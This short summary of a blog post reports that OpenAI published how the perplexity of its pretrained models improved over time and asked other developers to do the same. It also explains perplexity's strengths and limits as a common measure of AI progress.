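*AI #196*, a post on thezvi's blog, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, a first step towards a common measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company can calculate it for unreleased models and on the same text every year, which avoids benchmarks becoming too easy. But it leaves out post-training, and outsiders would also need to know each model's training compute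 to separate AI's contribution from that of larger training runs.
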